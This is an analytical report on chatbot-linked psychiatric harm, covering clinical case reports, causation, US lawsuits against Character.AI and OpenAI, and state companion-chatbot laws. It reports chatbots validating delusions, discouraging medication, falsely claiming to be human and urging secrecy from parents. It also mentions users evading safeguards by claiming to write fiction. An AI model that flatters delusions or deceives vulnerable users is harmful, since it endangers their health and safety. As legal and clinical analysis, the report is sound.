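The second patient, a 13-year-old girl, is closer to Jonas. *Digital Echo Chambers* (Aquilina, 2026) reports that her parents brought her to hospital after seven days of cold symptoms, confusion and no sleep. She heard the voices of ancestors and politicians and had grandiose delusions. When her parents confiscated her phone, they found thousands of messages to a chatbot, going back three months. The chatbot had falsely told her that someone she liked returned her feelings, and had suggested that she had supernatural powers. She later said,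 "I would stay up at night for 5 hours speaking to it."

The doctors looked for a physical illness because she had a slight fever and her confusion came and went. They found nothing that explained her condition, although she had probably had a virus. She had been drinking highly caffeinated energy drinks. She was lonely, and other children had bullied her. She had a history of anxiety, depressive symptoms and suicidal thoughts, and she had relatives with mood disorders. Her mania cleared within three weeks of treatment with olanzapine and a short course of sedatives. She became depressed about two months after she first came to hospital, and her diagnosis was bipolar disorder.

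That diagnosis makes it plausible that she would have fallen ill at some point without a chatbot. Aquilina concludes more cautiously that unregulated access can help to bring on or prolong serious illness alongside other risks. The chatbot's replies might have fed her delusions, or the conversations might have kept her awake, since lack of sleep can trigger mania in people prone to it. An operator would need different safeguards for each, because more sceptical replies would do little for a child who still stays up all night talking to the chatbot.

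### Judging cause in one case

Shah and Morrin's case is the best suited to examining cause, because the transcript, the examination, the partner's account and the patient's recollections are all available. It involves two harms, the manic episode and the refusal of treatment, which may have different causes.

The patient had used AI for several years at home and at work, apparently without trouble. He took the drugs before his symptoms began and before the conversation in the transcript, so ChatGPT probably did not start the episode. His questions became more grandiose as the conversation went on, as one would expect whether the replies fed his mania or it was developing by itself. The order of events is clearer for his refusal of olanzapine, which came after the advice against it.

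It is unclear whether his symptoms tracked his chatbot use. He improved over two weeks while hospital staff restricted his access to chatbots, but during that time he also took olanzapine, slept properly and was away from recreational drugs. When he later entered a private clinic, he was mildly manic again, although he had agreed to stay off ChatGPT. The evidence would be stronger if symptoms returned each time a patient resumed use while nothing else changed, but even promising cases tend to fall short of this. Abesadze, Fernandes and Rubin (2026), in *Conversational Artificial Intelligence and Neuropsychiatric Risk*, summarise the case of a 26-year-old woman whose delusions came back while she was still using a chatbot, but she had also stopped her medication.

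Several things other than the chatbot could explain the episode, including the drugs, almost a week without sleep, gambling debts, stress at work and an undetected bipolar disorder. Shah and Morrin consider the drugs the more likely cause and call any contribution from the chatbot speculative. The main alternative explanation for the refusal is mania itself, which often convinces people that they need no treatment.

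The episode would probably have happened without ChatGPT, but it is harder to judge whether the patient would still have refused olanzapine. He says that he grew dependent on the chatbot's feedback and started to ignore his family and doctors. But he refused olanzapine again in the private clinic, after the agreement to avoid ChatGPT, so he may not have needed its encouragement the first time. He later gave the same prompt to a different model, which replied with a suggestion to speak to a doctor. This shows that a better reply was possible, but it was not a fair comparison, because Nicholls and colleagues found that a long earlier conversation can change what a model writes.

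What OpenAI knew affects how far it is to blame for the episode, but not whether the chatbot caused it. OpenAI had acknowledged by May 2025 that sycophancy in GPT-4o could pose risks to mental health, but Shah and Morrin do not date the episode, so it may have happened before or after that. There is also no sign that OpenAI had noticed this user, whereas the Raines allege that its systems flagged their son's messages hundreds of times.

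On this evidence, ChatGPT reinforced the man's beliefs and probably contributed to his first refusal of treatment, but it probably did not cause his mania. A claim for damages for the whole illness would therefore be weak on causation, and a claim for only the delay in treatment would be stronger. Even so, the delay was short and its harm would be hard to measure.

### What one case can establish

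A single documented case can prove that something happens. Shah and Morrin's transcript, for example, is enough to refute a claim that ChatGPT would never talk a manic patient out of taking medication. Once such a case is public, similar cases are also easier to foresee.

A case can sometimes also show cause, particularly when the chatbot's influence led to a specific act. Abesadze and colleagues include the case of a 60-year-old man with no reported psychiatric history who replaced his table salt with sodium bromide based on information from a chatbot. The bromide poisoned him, causing paranoia and hallucinations. Researchers can check each of these steps in a way they can't check the growth of a belief. Bue's journey to the station is similar because it followed from a specific invitation.

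A case can also reveal a problem that doctors would otherwise misread. In another report from the review, a 19-year-old with a first episode of psychosis seemed not to respond to his tablets, but he was not taking them properly. His chatbot, which he regarded as the only one who understood him, had encouraged this by agreeing that all chemicals are poisons. He improved after his doctors switched him to long-acting injections, helped him change how he used the chatbot and restored his contact with other people. Because these changes were made together, nobody can tell how much each one helped.

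### Why collected cases give no rate

Abesadze and colleagues draw on 35 publications, which they describe as reported instances of psychotic symptoms that began or worsened around the time of AI use. Only five of the publications are about a single person. Others are reviews, commentaries or reports on several patients. One is a study of 36,070 users of Woebot, a therapy app, which found that they formed a good working bond with it. Another tested ChatGPT on three invented patients, and a third is an experiment from 2005.

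The review is more useful for the patterns it describes. The cases often involve a chatbot that validates a false belief, along with earlier mental illness, drug use, lack of sleep and very long conversations. Both patients described above fit most of this pattern. But sleeplessness and drug use are also common in psychosis unrelated to chatbots, and doctors may be more inclined to write up a case that resembles one they have read about.

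Adding up the cases in such sources would also count some people twice. One entry in the review describes a 56-year-old man with persecutory delusions and a history of heavy drinking whose case ended in homicide and suicide, a description that matches Soelberg. Another entry covers 36 cases from the news media, and he may well be among them.

Even a perfect list of cases would not show how many people used chatbots in a similar way and came to no harm. Worldwide, about 9 people in 100,000 die by suicide each year. If the rate were the same among 700 million chatbot users, about 63,000 would die by suicide in a year, or 1,200 a week, even if chatbots had no effect. Many would have used a chatbot shortly before. A death that follows a conversation with a chatbot is therefore not, by itself, evidence that the chatbot caused it. A judgement about cause has to rest on what the chatbot wrote and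 what the person did next.

The cases that become public are also unrepresentative, because journalists look for striking stories and lawyers look for clients with a claim. In October 2026 Tech Justice Law, a group that represents plaintiffs, announced three more suits against OpenAI, one of them over the death of a 15-year-old. People whom a chatbot talked out of suicide have no reason to call a lawyer. But many harms must also go unnoticed. Bue's family learned about Billie only because they opened Messenger the day after his fall, and the girl's parents found her messages only because they took away her phone.

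## What courts have decided and what remains alleged

As of October 2026, no known judgment holds a chatbot company liable for a user's death or injury. A commentator in ABA Journal's *Generative artificial intelligence developers face lawsuits over user suicides* expects that the first such judgment would set a precedent and could lead to more suits. So far, courts have mainly ruled on whether cases may continue.

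The best-known ruling was on a motion to dismiss, the defendants' early request to end the case. In ruling on such a motion, an American judge assumes the facts in the complaint are true and decides only whether the law would allow a claim based on them. If it would, the two sides exchange documents and question witnesses, a process called discovery, and a jury may eventually decide what happened. A claim that survives a motion to dismiss is therefore still unproven.

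### The Garcia order

Megan Garcia, Sewell Setzer's mother, sued Character Technologies (the maker of Character.AI), its founders Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, and Google. In an order signed on 20 May 2025, Judge Anne Conway of the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida let all but one of Garcia's claims go ahead (*Order*, 2025).

| Claim | Ruling | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
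| Product liability | Goes ahead | The app is a product so far as the claim concerns defects in the app |
| Negligence | Goes ahead | Releasing the app created a foreseeable risk that the defendants could control |
| Failure to warn | Goes ahead | Garcia says she would have kept Sewell off the app if she had known the dangers |
| Deceptive trade practices | Goes ahead | Characters allegedly insisted that they were real people |
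| Breach of a Florida law on simulated sexual activity shown to under-16s | Goes ahead | Neither side had properly argued whether the chats counted |
| Unjust enrichment | Goes ahead | Access to the app may not have been adequate payment for Sewell's fees and data |
| Intentional infliction of emotional distress | Dismissed | The conduct was not extreme enough in law, and was not directed at his mother |

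Product liability matters most to other families because it can be strict, meaning even a careful manufacturer may have to pay for a defect. Character Technologies argued that its app was a service, to which strict liability would not apply.

American courts also generally refuse to treat ideas, words and images as products. They have applied this rule to a video game that allegedly inspired a stabbing and to Dungeons & Dragons books. Without this rule, a novelist could be strictly liable for what a reader did. But an app can be defective in ways that have nothing to do with ideas. Conway cited a Florida case in which a person hit by a Lyft driver claimed that the ride-hailing company's app had distracted the driver. The trial court treated the app as a product because the complaint was about its design.

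Conway divided Garcia's complaint in the same way. Some of it concerned ideas expressed in the app, such as sexual conversations and remarks about suicide. The rest concerned the app itself, which allegedly did not confirm users' ages and gave them no way to report problems or exclude indecent content. Garcia also objected to the characters' human mannerisms, including stutters and dots that imitated typing. Conway allowed the product claims to proceed so far as they arose from defects in the app itself.

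Design is harder to separate from words in a chatbot than in a ride-hailing app. A character's "uhm", for example, is both a design choice and a word. Conway wrote that the harmful conversations were "only possible because of the alleged design defects", but this reasoning may be too broad, since no conversation on any app is possible without the app's design. A more useful test might be whether the operator could fix the problem without deciding which ideas users may hear. Age checks would pass that test, and reducing sycophancy probably would too, because sycophancy is not tied to any particular idea.

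In Jonas's case, the missing age check is clearly part of the design. Wren's advice to tell no one looks like an idea, unless the operator's persona instructions called for secrecy. To find out, his parents would need to see those instructions, which they could probably get only if their case reached discovery.

### Whether a chatbot's output is speech

All the defendants argued that the First Amendment's protection of free speech barred the whole suit. They relied on users' right to receive what the chatbot writes, not on any right of the chatbot itself, which Conway noted is not a person and has no constitutional rights. She agreed that the company could assert its users' right, much as a court had once allowed a beer seller to challenge a law on behalf of young male customers.

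The company still had to show that the output was speech. It compared its characters to those in video games, which receive First Amendment protection. Conway said the resemblance was not enough, because games are protected for communicating ideas and the defendants had not explained why "words strung together by an LLM" communicate ideas in the same sense.

Conway drew on an opinion by Justice Amy Coney Barrett in *Moody v. NetChoice*, a 2024 Supreme Court case about social media. Barrett reasoned that if a company writes an algorithm to remove posts that support a certain view, the algorithm carries out a human choice about expression. If the company instead tells an AI tool to remove "hateful" posts and the tool determines which posts are hateful, it is less clear that any human has made such a choice. Conway thought that Character.AI's output looked more like the second case. She declined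 to treat the output as speech at that early stage of the case, but she did not rule that it wasn't.

FIRE's *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc*, a case page from a free-speech organisation, calls the judge's analysis cursory and says that courts have rejected similar claims against other media for decades. The objection has some force, because people write the persona instructions and choose the training data, and readers can learn from a text without knowing who intended it. If no chatbot output counted as speech, the First Amendment would also not prevent a government from forbidding chatbots to criticise it.

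But treating the output as speech would not necessarily defeat every claim. In *Zamora v. Columbia Broadcasting System* (1979), which the order cites, the judge explained that courts protect media from suits of this kind so that especially sensitive members of the public do not limit what everyone else can watch. A broadcaster, however, sends everyone the same programme and cannot see who is in distress, whereas a chatbot writes for one person and can draw on that person's messages. Its operator could therefore respond differently to a suicidal user without changing what anyone else receives.

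Defendants in federal court normally can't appeal until the case ends. A judge can allow an earlier appeal on a legal question that is important to the case and open to reasonable disagreement. The *Brief of Amici Curiae* (2025) from the digital rights groups CDT and EFF supported such an appeal in Garcia. The case settled without an appeals court ruling on the question, so other judges may follow or reject Conway's reasoning.

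### The founders and Google

Shazeer and De Freitas objected that a Florida court had no power over them because they lived elsewhere. Garcia conceded that it had none under the ordinary rules, but argued that the company was merely the founders' "alter ego". That claim requires proof that they dominated the company completely and misused it in a way that caused the injury. Conway allowed Garcia to gather evidence on this and let the founders renew their objection after 90 days. Conway did not find that either man was to blame for Sewell's death.

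Google said it had neither made nor distributed Character.AI and was only an investor and a supplier of services. Garcia made two arguments in response, and Conway allowed both to proceed.

One theory of Google's liability was that it had supplied a component of Character.AI. A supplier can be liable if its component was defective and caused the harm, or if the supplier played a substantial role in building the component into a product that became defective as a result. Google would not have been a supplier if Character.AI had only used published technology similar to Google's. But Garcia alleged that the model behind Character.AI began at Google, and that the app could not have existed without Google's computing services.

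The other was that Google had aided and abetted the company's wrongdoing, which requires actual knowledge of it and substantial help. According to the complaint, Google's researchers had studied the dangers of LaMDA, the chatbot model that the founders worked on there, and Google refused to release it in 2021, citing its safety and fairness policies. In *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023), the Supreme Court rejected a claim that social media companies had aided terrorists who used the same services as everybody else. Conway contrasted those services with Google's, which were allegedly tailored to Character Technologies.

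Google later agreed to pay $2.7 billion in a deal that gave it a licence to the company's model and brought the founders back. *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy* (Dupré, 2026) reports that dozens of other employees left with them.

These rulings suggest how a court might treat the developer in Jonas's case. If the developer rents the same model to any company that pays, it could compare itself to Twitter. It would have more difficulty doing so if its engineers had helped adapt the model for a companion app aimed at teenagers and had seen tests in which the model reinforced delusions.

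### The settlement and the bankruptcy

In January 2026 Character.AI and Google agreed in principle to settle several of these suits. Fortune (2026) reported that the filings disclosed no terms and contained no admission of liability. The settlement covered five cases, including Garcia's, according to *Character.ai files for bankruptcy following lawsuits alleging ties to teen suicides* (2026), a CNN report published by Egypt Independent. As a result, no jury would decide whether the app had caused Sewell's death. Companies settle weak claims as well as strong ones to avoid the cost and publicity of a trial, so the settlement is poor evidence of whether the claims were sound.

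After Conway's order, Goldman warned in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed* that early victories like this might give plaintiffs false hope. More families still sued. Gibbs Mura's *Character.AI Lawsuits for Child and Teen Harm* describes a suit that the law firm filed in August 2026. In June 2026, Levine noted in *Character.AI & Google Settle Teen Chatbot Harm Lawsuits* that no court had found a defendant liable in the remaining cases.

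Character Technologies filed for bankruptcy in Delaware on 12 October 2026 under Chapter 11, which lets a company keep operating while it reorganises or sells its business. According to Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026), the company told the court that high costs, "coupled with potential litigation related liabilities and regulatory engagement", had contributed to its lack of cash. The lawsuits were therefore one of several reasons for the bankruptcy. The company had also lost its founders and faced much larger competitors.

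Character.ai reported assets of between $50 million and $100 million. It hoped to sell the business by the end of the year and will close the platform if no sale goes through. CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes* (2026) reported that Disney agreed to pay $20 million for a lasting but non-exclusive licence to Character.ai's intellectual property.

A Chapter 11 filing automatically pauses most lawsuits against the bankrupt company, though states can generally continue to enforce safety and consumer laws. Families with unpaid claims join the other creditors, and secured lenders are usually paid before them. The judge may also let a buyer take over the business free of many old claims. It therefore matters more whether a plaintiff can sue someone else, such as a wealthy investor or supplier.

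The filing raised another problem, because the company's assets include what users told its characters. A lonely teenager who confided in a character presumably did not expect the company's buyer to get those messages. On 14 October a large group of state attorneys general, the states' chief legal officers, told the court that any sale must deal with child safety, age checks and privacy. They reserved the right to object but did not yet oppose a sale, according to Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026). Law360's *AGs Say Character.AI Chats Must Be Protected In Ch. 11 Sale* also describes protecting minors and privacy as their main concerns.

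### The ChatGPT cases in California

Most of the private suits against OpenAI that Tech Justice Law has helped bring are in California's state courts. On 3 February 2026, Judge Stephen Murphy of the San Francisco Superior Court brought 12 suits together as Judicial Council Coordination Proceeding 5431 (*Order Re: Petition for Coordination*, 2026). They include the Raines' suit and the one for the estate of Suzanne Adams, whose son killed her.

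The plaintiffs who asked for this say that ChatGPT was unreasonably dangerous, and that OpenAI released it without proper safety tests or warnings. They blame features including flattery, constant availability, human-like displays of empathy and a memory that stores intimate details. Experiments support some of these claims better than others. Flattery changed people's judgements in Cheng and colleagues' experiments, but giving chatbots access to earlier conversations mostly made no difference to attachment in Kirk and colleagues' trial.

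In a coordinated proceeding, one judge handles the documents and legal arguments that the cases have in common. This avoids contradictory rulings, but the claims remain separate, so each family must still prove that ChatGPT harmed its own relative.

OpenAI supported coordination, while the Raines and the bank that represents Adams's estate opposed it. Murphy also paused all 12 cases until a trial judge was assigned, and during the pause neither side could ask the court to rule on whether the complaints were legally sound. His order decided nothing about OpenAI's responsibility. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that by October 2026 lawyers had filed four more suits that they expected to join the group.

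The estate of Stein-Erik Soelberg, Adams's son, sued separately in federal court. OpenAI asked Judge Richard Seeborg to dismiss or pause that case because state courts were already dealing with the same events. It relied on the Colorado River doctrine, which sometimes allows a federal judge to defer to a similar state case. The Answer San Diego reports that Seeborg refused on 13 April 2026. He doubted that the state case would settle everything in the federal one, and he rejected OpenAI's argument that the two suits were an improper attempt to recover twice.

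This ruling also leaves fault undecided. Its practical effect is that two courts may examine the same conversations and reach different conclusions.

### State claims about safety promises

Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026. On 14 October, Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia filed their own suits, which share lawyers and long identical passages. The Kentucky Attorney General (2026) had brought a similar suit against Character.AI, alleging in January that the company's limits on open-ended chats for under-18s applied only to users who reported being under 18.

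The eight states mainly accuse OpenAI of telling the public, and parents in particular, that ChatGPT was safe when it was not. Bernard and Hendrix list alleged signs of false reassurance, including the 12+ and 13+ age ratings that OpenAI claimed for its app, safeguards that users could easily get around, and an unkept promise to devote more computing power to safety research. The states also accuse OpenAI of using flattery and imitated emotion to keep users engaged and make them dependent, and of collecting children's data without proper consent.

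A state that sues a company over its safety promises usually has to prove that the company made a statement likely to mislead people about something that mattered to them. It does not usually have to prove that anyone was injured, so it avoids the hardest part of a wrongful death case. If a company tells parents that its app protects teenagers, and tests show that the app routinely helps simulated teenagers hide self-harm, the state can argue that the statement was false without testimony from bereaved parents.

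The court can then order the company to change its conduct or pay a penalty. For example, if a law allows up to $10,000 per violation and the judge counts 2,000 misleading notices, the penalty could reach $20 million, even if nobody who read them came to harm.

A private person who sues over deception generally has to prove more than a state does. Florida law required Garcia to allege a deceptive act, causation and actual damages. She alleged that Sewell believed the characters were real, but never specifically that he believed the therapist character had a licence. A state could object to the "licensed" label simply because it was likely to mislead.

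These claims also avoid two usual defences. The First Amendment does not protect misleading commercial statements, and a company cannot blame third parties for its own advertising. Tests with simulated users are also much stronger evidence for these claims, because the dispute is about how the product behaves rather than what it did to one person.

The approach has drawbacks, however. Penalties normally go to the state, so a family may receive nothing. A company can argue that words such as "trustworthy" are too vague to be a promise, or that its claims about its safeguards were true when it made them. An operator that promises nothing about safety is harder to sue on this basis, even if its chatbot is more dangerous.

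### Section 230

Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a 1996 federal law, prevents courts from treating an online service as the publisher or speaker of information that someone else provided. So a person defamed in a forum post usually has to sue the writer, not the forum. Conway does not discuss Section 230 in the Garcia order.

The defence fits Character.AI better than ChatGPT, because users create many of Character.AI's characters. If a user named a character "Bully Cheerleader" and wrote its description, the company could say that the user provided the harmful content.

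The reply is that the company's own system generates the character's sentences. A user might write a two-line description of a bully, but the system produces the bully's replies. Section 230 treats anyone responsible "in whole or in part" for creating content as a provider of it, so a company that helps create material loses protection for it. Garcia alleged that user-made characters depended mainly on the company's programming and training data.

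An operator that rents its model might argue that the developer was the "somebody else". Jonas's parents could answer that the operator helped create the replies by writing Wren's persona instructions. Their argument would be weaker if the operator had passed on the model's output without giving it any instructions.

### Terms of use and misuse

Most people accept a chatbot's terms of use without reading them. The terms may set a minimum age, forbid certain requests, limit what the company has to pay, or send disputes to a private arbitrator instead of a court. A company can also argue that a user who got around its safeguards misused the product. OpenAI makes this argument about Adam Raine, who it says avoided ChatGPT's warnings by pretending to write fiction.

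Misuse is a weaker defence when the company could have predicted it. Teenagers lie about their age, and some of the chatbots in Clark's test carried on even after the user's real age was revealed. If a safeguard stops working whenever someone mentions a story, a jury might consider that a defect. A determined adult who spends hours defeating several safeguards has a weaker case.

Children can also challenge the terms themselves, because in most American states a minor can cancel a contract. Garcia cancelled any contract Sewell had made, and Conway let her claim for his fees and data go ahead. An adult with severe dementia may also be able to cancel, but the family would have to prove that the person could not understand the agreement when accepting it.

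Arbitration can still delay a family's case, whatever its merits. In testimony published by the Senate Judiciary Committee (2025), a parent who had sued Character.AI said the company threatened years of appeals unless the family agreed to arbitrate, then refused to take part once arbitration had begun. The parent also said the company made the son give evidence while he was in a mental health institution, against the advice of those treating him. This is one side's account of the dispute.

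### Suicide as an intervening cause

Courts have traditionally treated suicide as the free act of the person who died, which breaks the legal link between an earlier wrong and the death. The main exceptions involve institutions such as hospitals and prisons, which control the person's surroundings. Garcia conceded that the defendants had no physical custody of Sewell but argued that their control over the app was equivalent. Conway found no legal authority for that argument.

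Garcia succeeded on another basis. Under Florida law, anyone who creates and can control a foreseeable risk of harming others has a duty to reduce it or protect people from it. Conway held that Garcia had alleged enough to establish such a duty. Conway's reasoning weakens the defence, since a suicide can hardly excuse a company that had a duty to guard against suicide. OpenAI would also struggle to call such a death unforeseeable, because it has itself estimated how many users show signs of suicidal planning.

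Plaintiffs who show that harm was foreseeable must still prove factual causation. In Adam Raine's case, OpenAI points to his earlier suicidal thoughts and to ChatGPT's repeated referrals to help. A jury could agree that OpenAI should have done more and still doubt that better replies would have saved him.

The defence matters less when a user's death is not a suicide. Thongbue Wongbandue and Jonas both fell by accident. The company could still blame each fall on something else, such as poor health or bad lighting, but not on a decision to die.

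### Duties to warn

A company may have to warn users about its product, or warn other people about a dangerous user. The two duties raise different problems.

Product warnings normally protect the user or, if the user is a child, give a parent the chance to act. Character.AI's app was rated suitable for children aged 12 and over until August 2024. Garcia says she would have kept Sewell away from it if she had known of the dangers. The defendants replied that she had not shown that she usually read warnings or restricted his access to technology. Conway did not require her to show this in the complaint, but a jury might want to hear about it.

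Under Florida law, a claim for failure to warn also fails if the plaintiff already knew the risk. Publicity about chatbot deaths helps later plaintiffs by making the harm more foreseeable to the company, but it also lets the company argue that parents knew the risk. That argument is much weaker if the parents, like many in Pew's survey, did not know that their child used a chatbot.

A duty to warn others is more controversial. In April 2025 a gunman killed two people at Florida State University, and a woman later sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged the attack. OpenAI asked a federal court to dismiss the suit, arguing that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn anyone, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*.

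In California and many other states, a therapist who learns that a patient seriously threatens an identifiable person must take steps to protect that person. The usual argument for giving OpenAI a similar duty compares it to a therapist, but a therapist knows the patient and is trained to judge threats, while a chatbot company has automatic flags, many of which are wrong. If OpenAI had to call the police about every alarming message, it would report many people who were writing fiction or venting anger, and others might stop confiding in ChatGPT.

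The company could do a lot without telling anyone outside the conversation. It could assign trained staff to read the most serious flags, and it could stop the chatbot from supporting suspicions about a named person. The chatbot could have refused to agree that Soelberg's mother had tried to poison him, and this would not have required anyone to call the police or judge whether he was dangerous.

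## Legal duties of chatbot companies and the safeguards they adopt

Courts usually consider a chatbot only after somebody has been hurt, but legislators can require safeguards beforehand. In *What 12 State ‘Companion Bot’ Laws Demand of AI Providers*, Tobey, Carr and Atleson (2026) count twelve American states that had passed laws on companion chatbots by September 2026. The laws in New York, California and Hawaii are already in force, and those in Colorado, Connecticut, Georgia, Idaho, Iowa, Nebraska, Oregon, Rhode Island and Washington take effect in 2027.

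All twelve require operators to tell users that they are talking to an AI and to have a protocol for users who express thoughts of suicide or self-harm. All but New York and Rhode Island add protections for minors. Their other requirements vary a good deal.

### Four state laws compared

The table compares the AI companion law from the New York Senate (2025), the California Legislature's *Companion chatbots* (2025), the Colorado General Assembly's *Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Operator Requirements* (2026) and the Connecticut General Assembly's *An Act Concerning Online Safety* (2026).

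| | New York | California | Colorado | Connecticut |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In force | Yes | Yes | From January 2027 | From January 2027 |
| Notice that the chatbot is AI | At the start (at most once a day) and every three hours | If a reasonable person would be misled; known minors also get a reminder every three hours | Repeatedly | If a reasonable person would be misled: always visible, or daily at the start and every three hours (hourly for minors) |
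| Extra protection for minors | None | Measures against sexual images and sexual suggestions | No rewards for engagement; measures against sexual content and simulated emotional dependence; parental tools | Measures against a long list of harms, including manipulation and secrecy; parental tools |
| Crisis protocol | Detect suicidal thoughts and self-harm, and refer the user to help | Prevent suicidal content, refer the user and publish the protocol | Refer the user to a crisis service | As in California, plus imminent violence and a further referral if the danger continues |
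| Finding out who is a minor | No duty | No duty; protections apply if the operator knows | Operator must estimate users' ages | No duty; protections apply if the operator knows or has reason to believe |
| Enforcement | Attorney general; up to $15,000 a day | Injured people can sue | Annual reports to the attorney general | Attorney general only |

Whether a general-purpose chatbot has to comply depends on how each state's law defines the systems it covers. California's law covers human-like systems that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship, and exempts bots used "only" for purposes such as customer service or research. ChatGPT is probably covered, since people also use it for many other purposes. New York's law covers only systems that remember earlier sessions, ask unprompted emotional questions and keep up a dialogue on personal matters. It also exempts systems designed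 and marketed mainly for efficiency, research or technical help, so ChatGPT's operator has a better argument that the law doesn't apply. Colorado's law applies to any publicly available AI that primarily simulates human conversation. Idaho and Iowa also define chatbots broadly, according to Morrison Foerster's *Connecticut Enacts Sweeping AI Law* (2026).

Connecticut's law does not cover a company that supplies a model to others if that company does not alone determine how the model reaches users. In Jonas's case, the law would impose duties on the operator but not on the developer.

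### Notices and honest answers

A periodic notice would have done little for Thongbue Wongbandue. The notice at the start of his exchange with "Big sis Billie" did not stop him, and the exchange was probably too short to trigger a reminder that appears every three hours. He needed a truthful answer when he asked whether she was real. Connecticut requires operators to take reasonable measures to stop a companion chatbot from claiming to be human, including when the user asks. The rule covers users of every age, and Washington has a similar one.

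Jonas may have known all along that Wren was a program, and reminding him of that would not have shown him that Wren was wrong about his classmates.

### Which minors the laws protect

California's protections for minors begin when the operator "knows" that a user is a minor, which gives companies a reason not to find out. Jonas gave a false age, so the operator could say it did not know he was a minor, unless he later told Wren the truth.

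Connecticut and Oregon extend the duty to operators with reason to believe that a user is under 18. The Future of Privacy Forum's analysis *SB 5 in Five* suggests that this standard may require companies to consider contextual signals. Messages about homework and teachers might count. But Connecticut also excuses an operator that had reason to believe, before providing the companion, that the user was an adult. The operator could argue that Jonas's false age gave it that reason.

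Colorado requires operators to estimate users' ages using "commercially reasonable" or generally accepted methods. Georgia imposes a similar duty, but Tobey and colleagues say it applies only where proportionate to the risk that the user will reach sexually explicit material.

California's specific protections deal with sexual material and reminders to take a break, so they would not have covered Wren's worst advice even if the operator had known Jonas's age. Connecticut requires measures to stop a companion from discouraging a minor from seeking an appropriate adult's help, and Wren did something close to that.

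Connecticut also addresses manipulation that is "intended to extend interaction". Its examples include encouraging secrecy from parents and simulating loneliness or guilt when a minor tries to leave, much like the goodbye messages in De Freitas's audit. Intent could be hard to prove if the model produced such a message without anyone asking for it. The rule about discouraging help does not require intent, which would help Jonas's parents.

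### Crises that the protocols miss

The protocol Connecticut requires must use evidence-based methods to detect statements "clearly indicating" a risk of suicide, self-harm or imminent physical violence. If such statements continue after a first referral, the chatbot must refer the user again, following clinical best practice. FPF points out that the law defines neither standard.

Some other states' laws also cover eating disorders or severe emotional crises, but the New York, California and Connecticut statutes do not mention delusions. Jonas could have written every night that his classmates were planning to attack him without triggering a protocol, as long as he did not also talk of hurting himself or them.

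### Who can enforce the laws

In California, a person injured by a violation of the statute can sue for their actual losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater, and recover reasonable legal fees. If an operator failed to show a known minor 30 required reminders and a court counted each omission as a violation, the minimum award would be $30,000, even if the family could prove only a small loss. Families can avoid much of the argument over what a reasonable operator would have done, but they must still prove that the violation caused some injury.

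It also leaves other legal claims, such as negligence, intact. New York's penalties go to a suicide prevention fund instead of to the injured person, and only the attorney general can enforce Connecticut's rules on companion chatbots.

Colorado has left some details to regulators. The state Attorney General's Office filed draft rules on 11 August 2026, and the Colorado Department of Law's *Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (2026) set a hearing to begin on 26 October. From July 2027, operators must also send annual reports, which the state will publish, according to Colorado Legislative Council Staff's *HB 26-1263* (2026).

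### The stricter test that Connecticut dropped

The Connecticut General Assembly's *Substitute Bill No. 5* (2026), an earlier version of the state's law, set a much stricter test. It would have barred an operator from offering a companion to a minor if it was "reasonably foreseeable" that the companion was "capable of" certain harms, such as encouraging self-harm.

The capability test is stricter than a duty to take reasonable measures because it depends on what the product can do, however much effort the operator has made. Suppose an operator adds good filters to a companion chatbot and then runs 10,000 test conversations with simulated teenagers. In three of them, the chatbot still discourages the teenager from seeking help. A court might well find the operator's measures reasonable. Under the capability test, however, the results would show that the harm was foreseeable, and the operator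 could not offer the chatbot to minors at all. Avoiding tests would not necessarily help, because published studies have made such failures foreseeable for the whole industry. Since no developer can guarantee that a language model will never produce a bad reply, the test could have amounted to a ban on companion chatbots for minors.

According to Hunton's *Connecticut Signs Comprehensive AI Bill into Law*, the version that Connecticut enacted on 27 May 2026 instead lets an operator serve minors if its measures "meet or exceed industry standards". This may be even weaker than a duty of reasonable care, because an industry standard depends on what companies already do or have agreed to do, while a judge applying reasonable care can find that a whole industry has been careless.

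The enacted Connecticut text does not contain the capability test, although Tobey and colleagues still attribute it to the state. The confusion is understandable because the Connecticut Office of Legislative Research's *OLR Bill Analysis* (2026) used similar language to summarise an amended version of the bill.

The legislature also narrowed the earlier bill's provision on sycophancy, which covered chatbots that put validating a minor's beliefs ahead of accuracy or safety. The final law mentions only excessive praise intended to prolong use, which would not cover a chatbot that agrees with a user's delusion without praising them. The legislature removed provisions that would have let families sue for punitive damages and required peer-reviewed trial data before a chatbot could offer minors mental health services. The final law instead calls for developers of such chatbots to use clinical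 best practices.

### Federal bills and the FTC's inquiry

No federal law specifically requires chatbot companies to test for or guard against harm to children, as Americans for Responsible Innovation's *It's Time for Accountability* (2026) noted on 30 November. In June, the House of Representatives passed a package on children's online safety by 267 votes to 117, but left out the duty of care that senators consider essential, according to Stanciuc's *US House passes kids online safety package, setting up a Senate fight* (2026).

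The Senate Commerce Committee then unanimously approved its own bills. They would require AI companies to offer "family accounts", through which parents could manage a child's access to chatbots (Birnbaum, 2026, *Meta, Google Online Child Safety Rules Advance in US Senate*). Several senators have called the House version "toothless" (Law360, *Senate Version Of Kids' Online Safety Legislation Clears Panel*). But Roll Call's *Kids online safety push clouded by House-Senate divide* (2026) describes the disputed duty of care as one for social media, so it might not apply to chatbot companies even if it becomes law.

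Senators have also introduced other chatbot bills. The CHATBOT Act would let parents set time limits and turn off rewards and notifications. The SAFE KIDS Act would create a federal framework for child safety, privacy and parental control, according to Ripon Advance's *Bipartisan bill to protect children from AI chatbot harm sponsored by Curtis* (2026). A third bill would forbid companion chatbots from encouraging self-harm or engaging in romance with children, according to News 12's *Sens. Kim, Husted introduce bipartisan bill to regulate AI companion chatbots* (2026).

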